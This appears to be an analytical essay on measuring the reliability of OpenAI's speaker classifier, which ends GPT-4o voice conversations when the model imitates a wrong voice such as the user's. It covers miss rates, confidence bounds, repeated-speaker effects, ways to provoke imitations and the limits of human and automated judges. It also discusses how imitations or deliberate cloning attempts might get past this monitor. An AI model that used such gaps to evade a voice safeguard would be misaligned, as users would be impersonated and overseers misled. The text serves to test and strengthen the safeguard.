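Noise in a car should affect the speech model more than the classifier, which checks only GPT-4o's output. The most likely effect is therefore more imitations, which would agree with the correlation that OpenAI found between some imitations and near-silent messages. If imitations were ten times as common in noisy surroundings and recall stayed the same, ten times as many would get past the classifier. (Precision would actually improve. With one wrong voice in 100 conversations and a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, about 20% of alarms would be right instead of 2.3%.)

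But recall might not stay the same. OpenAI notes that its voice conversations have more turns than text chats, and that these turns are more often truncated or malformed. A reply that breaks off after a second gives any speaker check very little audio to analyze. If the test clips were mostly complete, a recall of 1.0 is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles such fragments.

### Is the remaining risk minimal?

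OpenAI concludes that the risk is minimal because imitation is rare and its classifier ends the conversation when it happens. If $q$ is the share of conversations in which GPT-4o uses a wrong voice, the share with a wrong voice that the classifier misses is

$$q(1-R)$$

With a recall of exactly 1, this is zero for any value of $q$. OpenAI's conclusion also holds if the true recall is somewhat lower. If one conversation in 1,000 had a wrong voice and the true recall were only 0.95, the classifier would miss a wrong voice in one of every 20,000 conversations, which is a small risk for an individual user.

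The rarity of the fault therefore matters at least as much as the classifier, but OpenAI has not published how often the fault occurs. If one conversation in 100 had a wrong voice, the same 95% recall would miss one case in every 2,000 conversations.

A small risk per conversation can still produce many cases in a popular product. In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features such as Voice and Dictation. If a tenth of them had one voice conversation a week, and one conversation in 20,000 contained an undetected wrong voice, there would be 750 such cases every week. This calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI has since replaced the model and many of these people use only dictation.

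The conclusion is weaker for harms that occur before the classifier reacts. A user who hears their own voice for several seconds has already had the experience that people object to, even if the conversation then ends. OpenAI counts that as a success, which is fair for preventing long imitations, but it means the figures can't show that users rarely hear themselves.

The evidence on deliberate misuse is mostly qualitative. OpenAI asked its red teamers to stress-test the protections, and their work covered fraud and impersonation. But its description of the classifier test doesn't mention any attempt to get a wrong voice past the check. Someone trying to clone a voice would keep trying until something worked, so recall measured on clips that weren't designed to fool the classifier is a poor guide to that risk.

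The figures are fair evidence that GPT-4o was unlikely to hold a long conversation in a voice clearly different from the preset without the classifier stopping it. They are much weaker evidence about short imitations and about imitations of users who sound like the preset.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's announcements of later speech models give no newer precision or recall figures for a speaker check. The later models include gpt-realtime in August 2025, GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, and the GPT-Live models in July 2026, which became available to developers in September.

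OpenAI has published other measurements of its voice products. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that a small speech model improved by 18.6 percentage points at following instructions. The post gives no figures for custom voices, but claims that the new models keep the voice more consistent and closer to the original sample, with more natural tones and better accuracy across dialects. OpenAI also tested a transcription model on recordings of background noise, with stretches of speech and silence. The model produced about 90% fewer invented words than the older Whisper v2. OpenAI had found that voice imitation correlated with similar conditions, so it could play such recordings to its speech models and check the voice of the answers.

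The GPT-Live report has scores for eight categories of content, including self-harm and illicit behaviour, but none for the voice. Some of its tests use real recordings from users who agreed to share them. These recordings partly address OpenAI's warning about synthesized speech, but only in tests of what the models say.

OpenAI's descriptions of its controls have changed more than its figures. The safety section of OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) repeats most of what OpenAI told developers in August 2025, but omits the sentence about preset voices as a protection against impersonation. By then some customers could have custom voices, so the sentence would not have been true for every customer. Its removal isn't evidence that OpenAI dropped the speaker check.

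For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that GPT-Live uses nine predefined voices, "with safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice". Of these later announcements, this one comes closest to describing the control from 2024. The safeguards could be training, an output classifier or both.

OpenAI says in the same announcement that Advanced Voice Mode used silence to detect the end of a user's turn, and could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4o sometimes imitated users because it misjudged whose turn it was, although OpenAI mentions the mistake only as a reason for awkward interruptions. GPT-Live-1 handles turns better. OpenAI reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a benchmark of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. If mistaken turns are the main cause of imitation, the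 new models should imitate their users less often, but OpenAI has published no test of this.

#### Voices made by customers

The largest change is in who can create a voice. In 2024, GPT-4o could use only a few voices that OpenAI had made with actors. An OpenAI developer guide now describes two ways to make a new one. In one, any customer of its developer platform can generate a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. An organization can keep up to 100 of these voices. This method requires no recording or proof of consent because there is no speaker to copy. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for an imitation of a named person.

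OpenAI lets only eligible customers copy a real voice, and limits each organization to 20 voices. The customer must upload a sample of up to 60 seconds and a separate recording of the speaker reading a sentence of consent. The service rejects the recordings if they come from different speakers. OpenAI therefore describes a form of speaker verification in its current products, applied when a customer creates a voice, but it gives no error rates for this check.

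OpenAI prints the consent sentence in the guide, and it is the same for everyone who speaks a given language, so an impostor can prepare a cloned recording in advance. The restriction to eligible customers is therefore probably the stronger protection.

These changes limit how far the 2024 results apply to current products. OpenAI tested the old classifier on a few familiar voices, whereas a check on GPT-Live-1 may have to recognize a voice that a customer has just created. OpenAI warns that generated voices may not be unique, so two customers may end up with similar ones. It also advises developers to repeat the written description in the instructions for each session, which suggests that the stored voice doesn't fully determine how the model sounds. If a developer leaves the description out, the voice might change slightly, and a strict speaker check could classify it as the wrong one.

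## How could a developer show that the control is reliable?

A developer could count how often users hear the assistant speak in the wrong voice, per conversation or per hour of speech. This is the measure that matters to users, but no one appears to have published it for a product.

### The end-to-end failure rate

Let $q$ again be the share of conversations with a deviation (a stretch of speech in a wrong voice), and let $m=1-R$ be the share of deviations that the classifier misses. The failure rate is their product:

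$$r=q\,m$$

Suppose the voice deviates from the preset in one conversation in 1,000, and the classifier misses at most 1% of those deviations. Up to one conversation in 100,000 would then have a missed deviation, or up to 100 a day for a service with ten million daily conversations. All three inputs are invented, and a developer would have to measure them.

The developer must also measure $q$ and $m$ on the same kind of conversation. Suppose 90% of conversations take place in quiet rooms, where one in 10,000 has a deviation and the classifier misses 1% of those. The other 10% take place in cars and crowds, where one in 100 has a deviation and the classifier misses 20%. The true failure rate is

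$$0.9\times0.0001\times0.01+0.1\times0.01\times0.2\approx0.0002$$

or one conversation in 5,000. A developer who counted deviations across all traffic but tested the classifier only on quiet conversations would arrive at about one in 92,000, which is 18 times too low.

Deviations that the classifier catches also reach the user if the audio plays before the alarm. If the user hears $d$ seconds before the block, and a missed deviation lasts $\ell$ seconds, the average amount of wrong-voice speech per conversation is

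$$q\,\bigl[(1-m)\,d+m\,\ell\bigr]$$

With $d=4$, $\ell=60$ and the same $q$ and $m$, users hear 4.56 seconds of wrong-voice speech per 1,000 conversations, and 3.96 of those come from deviations that the classifier caught. Halving the time to block would reduce this total more than eliminating misses would. A developer should therefore report both the missed cases and how many seconds of wrong-voice speech users hear.

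### What a perfect score proves

If the true miss rate is $m$ and the test cases are independent, the probability of no misses in $n$ deviations is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 20 deviations the limit is 13.9%, with 300 it is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A classifier that catches all 300 deviations in a test could therefore still miss one in 100 in general. ISO/IEC (2021) gives the same rule and 300-case example in its standard for testing biometric systems, but warns that the rule overstates confidence in such tests, where errors usually have more than one source of variation.

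OpenAI reported a recall of 1.0 without the number of deviations, so outsiders can't calculate a limit for it.

A single miss in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Estimating the miss rate takes far more data than setting an upper limit on it. ISO/IEC also gives the rule of thumb that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. If a classifier misses 1% of deviations, the tester needs about 3,000 deviations to see 30 errors, or about three million conversations if one in 1,000 has a deviation. Eleven errors are enough for a margin of 50%.

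The deviation rate has its own margin of error. If listeners find ten deviations in 10,000 conversations, the 95% upper limit on $q$ is about 17 in 10,000. Combined with a miss limit of 1%, this allows 170 missed cases a day in the earlier example instead of 100. (The two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.)

#### Repeated voices

A test often contains many clips of each speaker, and these clips are not independent. A user who sounds like the preset voice may get past the classifier every time, so a tenth clip of the same person adds little information. Biometrics researchers call such people "wolves" because the system often mistakes them for someone else.

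Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish. If each speaker contributes $k$ clips and the results for one speaker have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(k-1)}$$

If a test uses 300 clips from 20 speakers, 15 each, and the correlation between clips from the same speaker is 0.3, the divisor is $1+0.3\times14=5.2$. The 300 clips then count as about 58 independent ones, and the upper limit after a perfect score rises from 1% to about 5%. In the example with ten million conversations a day, this would allow 500 missed cases instead of 100.

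| Clips | Speakers | Effective cases | Upper limit with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 20 | 58 | 5.1% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 66 | 4.5% |
| 660 | 132 | 300 | 1.0% |

Recording ten times as many clips of the same 20 people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed the number of speakers divided by $\rho$, here about 67. Recording five clips from each of 132 speakers gives a much larger effective number with less than a quarter of the recordings. ISO/IEC likewise tells testers that the number of people matters more than the number of trials. *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Wu, Martin and colleagues, 2017) found that reusing speakers increases both the standard error and the uncertainty about it.

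The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption that a developer can't check from a perfect score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a clustered standard error, which treats each group as a single observation if its results are perfectly correlated. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups to see how much the result varies. With no misses, both methods estimate zero uncertainty because the results don't vary. The developer could instead lower the classifier's threshold until misses appear and then check whether they cluster by speaker.

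The design effect is also only a rough guide for a test with no misses, since it describes the variance of an average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers a Bayesian alternative in which each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. A simple model of this kind, in which each speaker's miss rate follows a beta distribution and the correlation is still 0.3, gives an upper limit of 2.9% for the 300 clips. The 5% figure is therefore somewhat cautious, but both are well above 1%. The difference between them deserves little weight with only 20 speakers, since *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for clustered methods at about 50 groups.

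### Finding rare deviations

At one deviation per 1,000 conversations, listeners would have to check about 300,000 random conversations to find 300. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of listening. Splitting the failure rate into two factors saves no work here, because if listeners find no missed deviation in those 300,000 conversations, the same rule already gives an upper limit of one in 100,000 for the failure rate.

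A developer cannot measure its classifier's recall using only the cases the classifier flagged. Those cases exclude every deviation it missed, so the measured recall would always be 100%.

A better approach is to run a second detector, built separately and set to flag anything slightly suspicious, and have listeners check what it flags. Listeners also have to check some of the conversations it doesn't flag. Suppose the second detector flags 10,000 of a million conversations, listeners confirm 950 deviations among them, and the classifier caught all 950. Listeners then check 3,000 of the other 990,000 conversations and find nothing. Up to 0.1% of those 990,000, or 990 conversations, could still contain a deviation, and the classifier could have missed every one, so the data would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 51%.

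Such a bad result is unlikely if the second detector works well, but the developer has to show that it does. One way is to plant known deviations in the conversations it receives and count how many it flags. Another is capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the classifier finds 900 confirmed deviations, the second detector finds 800, and 760 appear in both sets. If the two detectors make independent errors, the total is about

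$$\frac{900\times800}{760}\approx947$$

and the classifier has missed about 47, or 5%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. Both detectors will probably miss users who sound like the preset, and the estimate will then be too low.

During such a test, the classifier should record its alarms without ending the conversation, so that the developer can measure how long each deviation lasts. This exposes testers to imitations that the product would normally stop, so they should first agree to that and to the storage of their recordings. They should use the product as customers do, including in cars and for long sessions.

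#### Provoked deviations

Waiting for spontaneous deviations from the preset voice is slow, so a developer will also want to provoke them. It could play coughs and near-silent messages to the speech model, remove the marker at the end of the user's turn, or insert one second of the user's voice into the model's own output. With a few hundred speakers, this could quickly produce thousands of deviations.

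Deliberately induced imitations may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones. Inserting a clear second of the user's voice probably produces a clear and lasting imitation, whereas a spontaneous deviation might last one word or end up halfway between the user's voice and the preset. Synthetic user speech could also make tests differ from real use, because it may lack noise and cross-talk.

A difference in length alone between provoked and spontaneous deviations can make the measured miss rate very different from the rate in use. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of deviations shorter than two seconds and 0.5% of longer ones. If 1% of provoked deviations and 25% of spontaneous ones are short, the measured miss rate is 0.7% and the rate in use is 5.4%.

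A developer with even a few dozen spontaneous cases of imitation can correct for differences between them and the provoked cases. It can compare the two groups by length and similarity to the preset voice, then give more weight to the provoked cases that resemble the spontaneous ones. This corrects only for the differences that were measured. ISO/IEC requires testers to report results on artificial and real samples separately and to justify the use of artificial ones. It also warns that artificial data can bias a test in favour of systems that model the data in a similar way. Similarly, a classifier that the developer trained on provoked imitations may do well on more imitations of the same kind.

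The standard also excludes people whose recordings the developer used to build or tune the system. OpenAI says that in some cases it used insights from its red teamers to generate targeted synthetic data, but it does not say whether it did so for voice imitation. If it did, the red teamers' voices would be a poor choice for the final test.

### Who decides that a voice is wrong?

To count the classifier's misses, a developer needs a judge to decide which clips contain a wrong voice. If the judge uses the same embedding network as the classifier, it will label a wrong voice that fools the network as correct, and the miss won't be counted. *ISO/IEC 19795-1*, the biometric standard, has a similar rule that testers correcting mislabelled data shouldn't rely solely on the output of the algorithm they are testing.

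A second embedding network takes little compute and can score every conversation. But two networks trained on the same recordings with the same objective may fail on the same voices. The developer should choose a second network with different training data and, if possible, a different architecture, and then check how often their scores differ.

*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding networks with audio-language models, which take in speech and answer questions about it. The study used 606 English dialogues from television, business meetings, studio recordings and synthesized speech, each with five turns by one speaker. Each dialogue had three versions: one unchanged, one with a single turn converted to a voice of the opposite sex, and one with that same turn converted to a similar voice. Human annotators checked all 1,818 versions. Each system received the five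 turns and a reference clip and had to decide whether the speaker stayed the same.

The table shows some of the results. For the last column, the judge had to choose which of the three versions of the turn was in the original voice.

| Judge | Unchanged dialogues accepted | Opposite-sex voice caught | Similar voice caught | Original voice chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 81.5% |
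| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% | 45.5% | 12.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 72.9% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 40.7% |
| WavLM, turns compared with each other | 91.8% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 93.2% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, turns compared with each other | 36.0% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 99.2% |
| WavLM, turns compared with the reference | 79.3% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 82.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, turns compared with the reference | 8.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 91.0% |

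No judge was accurate enough to label a safety test. If unchanged and altered dialogues count equally, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The best embedding method reached 64.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 audio-language models, reached 64.7%.

The embedding networks are probably better than these figures suggest. When ECAPA-TDNN could compare three candidate voices with the speaker's other turns, it chose the original 99.2% of the time, so it separates the voices well. Its weakness as a detector came largely from the threshold. Lee and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for both networks in these comparisons, although their tests showed that the best threshold varies substantially between methods. They also flagged a dialogue if any of its five turns fell below the threshold. If errors are independent, a method that wrongly flags 18.5% of turns will accept only 36% of unchanged dialogues.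 A developer that sets the threshold for its own preset voices should do better.

Developers should be cautious about using converted voices as test material. Both networks caught similar voices almost as often as opposite-sex ones, which should be much easier to detect. The networks may have reacted partly to traces of the conversion software. If so, they would do worse on imitations that come straight from a speech model, which have no such traces.

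Audio-language models have a different fault, which is that the words of a conversation make them worse at judging the voice. When Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' turns as text, the share of opposite-sex voices that GPT-4o-audio caught fell from 32.8% to 6.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 71.6% to 46.8%. Most of the models tended to accept any dialogue that read naturally. This fault is especially serious in a judge of imitation, because an assistant's reply in the user's voice usually reads naturally. A developer who uses such a model should withhold the transcript and supply a reference clip. Without the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 38.4% of opposite-sex voices.

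In a further test, three people ranked four clips by similarity to a reference speaker. One clip was a real recording, and the others came from three voice-cloning systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same top clip as they did in 48% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be better, but a developer would have to show that on its own recordings.

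#### Human listeners

Listeners are the natural standard because the harm depends on what people hear, but their judgements vary. Deja and colleagues analysed 730,308 ratings from earlier tests at Amazon, in which at least 20 listeners rated each of 18,493 pairs of recordings from 0 (completely different speakers) to 100 (the same speaker). When they split the listeners randomly into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.84. An automatic measure can't be expected to match listeners' ratings much more closely than those ratings match each other.

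The absolute correlation between the embeddings' cosine distance and listeners' average ratings was 0.63 for the best of three networks and 0.31 for the worst. Even the best accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the ratings. A small additional model trained on the ratings raised the correlation to 0.78. It also reached 0.76 on one-second pieces, but the researchers gave each piece the rating of its whole recording instead of having listeners rate it separately, so this result is weak evidence of how people judge a one-second deviation.

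The correlation between the two groups is based on averages over many listeners. A single listener is much less reliable, and because deviations are rare, even a careful listener's reports would be mostly false. If listeners wrongly reported a deviation in 1% of normal conversations, a review of 300,000 conversations containing 300 real deviations would yield about 3,000 false reports.

A separate embedding network can search all the recordings, and a single listener can check each clip it flags, along with a random sample of the others. Several new listeners then decide the disputed cases. They should hear the clip next to a sample of the preset and a sample of the user, without knowing the classifier's result, and choose which voice is closer or answer "neither". Some trials should use a stranger's voice in place of the user's, to show how often listeners hear a likeness by chance. The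 report should keep clips that listeners can't agree on as a separate group, because a classifier is most likely to fail on these borderline cases.

### What a developer should report

*ISO/IEC 19795-1* is a good starting point, because a speaker check is a biometric system even when the speaker is a machine. It makes the number of test subjects, their demographics, the thresholds and any excluded cases mandatory parts of a report. It discourages single summary figures such as the equal error rate and asks for the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at each threshold tested. A report on voice imitation also needs the speech model's own error rate:

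| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the speech model and classifier, threshold, preset voices, and what happens after an alarm |
| Deviations | Conversations and hours checked, how the developer selected them, and deviations found |
| Misses | Number missed, separately for spontaneous and provoked deviations, with upper limits that allow for repeated speakers |
| Speakers | Number of different users, clips per user, sex, accent, and confirmation that none took part in tuning |
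| Languages | The same counts for each language |
| Time to block | Median, 95th percentile and maximum number of seconds of wrong-voice speech that users heard |
| False alarms | Number per hour of correct speech and per conversation, by preset, language and speaking style |
| Judges | Who labelled the clips, how often they agreed, and the definition of a deviation they used |
| Exclusions | Rules for leaving out clips, fixed before the test, and the number left out |

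A developer has to define a deviation before seeing the results. The definition might count any stretch of speech of at least half a second that most listeners attribute to a different person. Without such a rule, someone can later dismiss a missed clip as too slight to matter.

A developer that reports results by language needs enough test cases in each one. If a test has 300 deviations spread evenly over 20 languages, each language has only 15 cases, and even with a perfect score its miss rate could be as high as 18%. A developer that can't collect 300 cases for every language could concentrate on the languages with the most users or the most complaints, and publish the wider limits on the miss rate for the others.

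False alarms per hour are easier to compare between products than precision, which depends on how many wrong voices the test contained. They are also easy to measure, since correct speech is plentiful. If the classifier raises no false alarms in 3,000 independent hours of correct speech, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is at most one in 1,000 hours. The recordings should include whispering, laughter and singing if the product can produce them, in roughly the proportions users ask for.

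Users who sound like the preset need a separate test. Suppose the classifier fails for the 1% of users whose voices are closest to the preset and works perfectly for everyone else. A random sample of 300 users would include none of that 1% about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 300 people barely rules out this possibility. The developer should score several thousand voices against each preset, recruit perhaps 100 people from the closest 1%, and report their miss rate separately. Similar voices can be hard to tell apart. *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech* reports an equal error rate for distinguishing twin siblings of 20% with five-second samples and still 10% with 30-second samples.

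The developer should repeat the test whenever it updates the speech model, even if the classifier stays the same. A new model may deviate more often, or its imitations may be better and harder to catch. Replaying old clips wouldn't reveal either change, so the developer has to generate new deviations from the same inputs. It can start with a short test of one deviation from each of 59 speakers, which will show at least one miss 95% of the time if the miss rate has risen to 5%. Passing this test doesn't prove that the rate is still 1%, which again takes about 300 independent cases. The developer should also test new presets, languages and codecs, and a provider of custom voices could run the short test automatically whenever a customer creates one.
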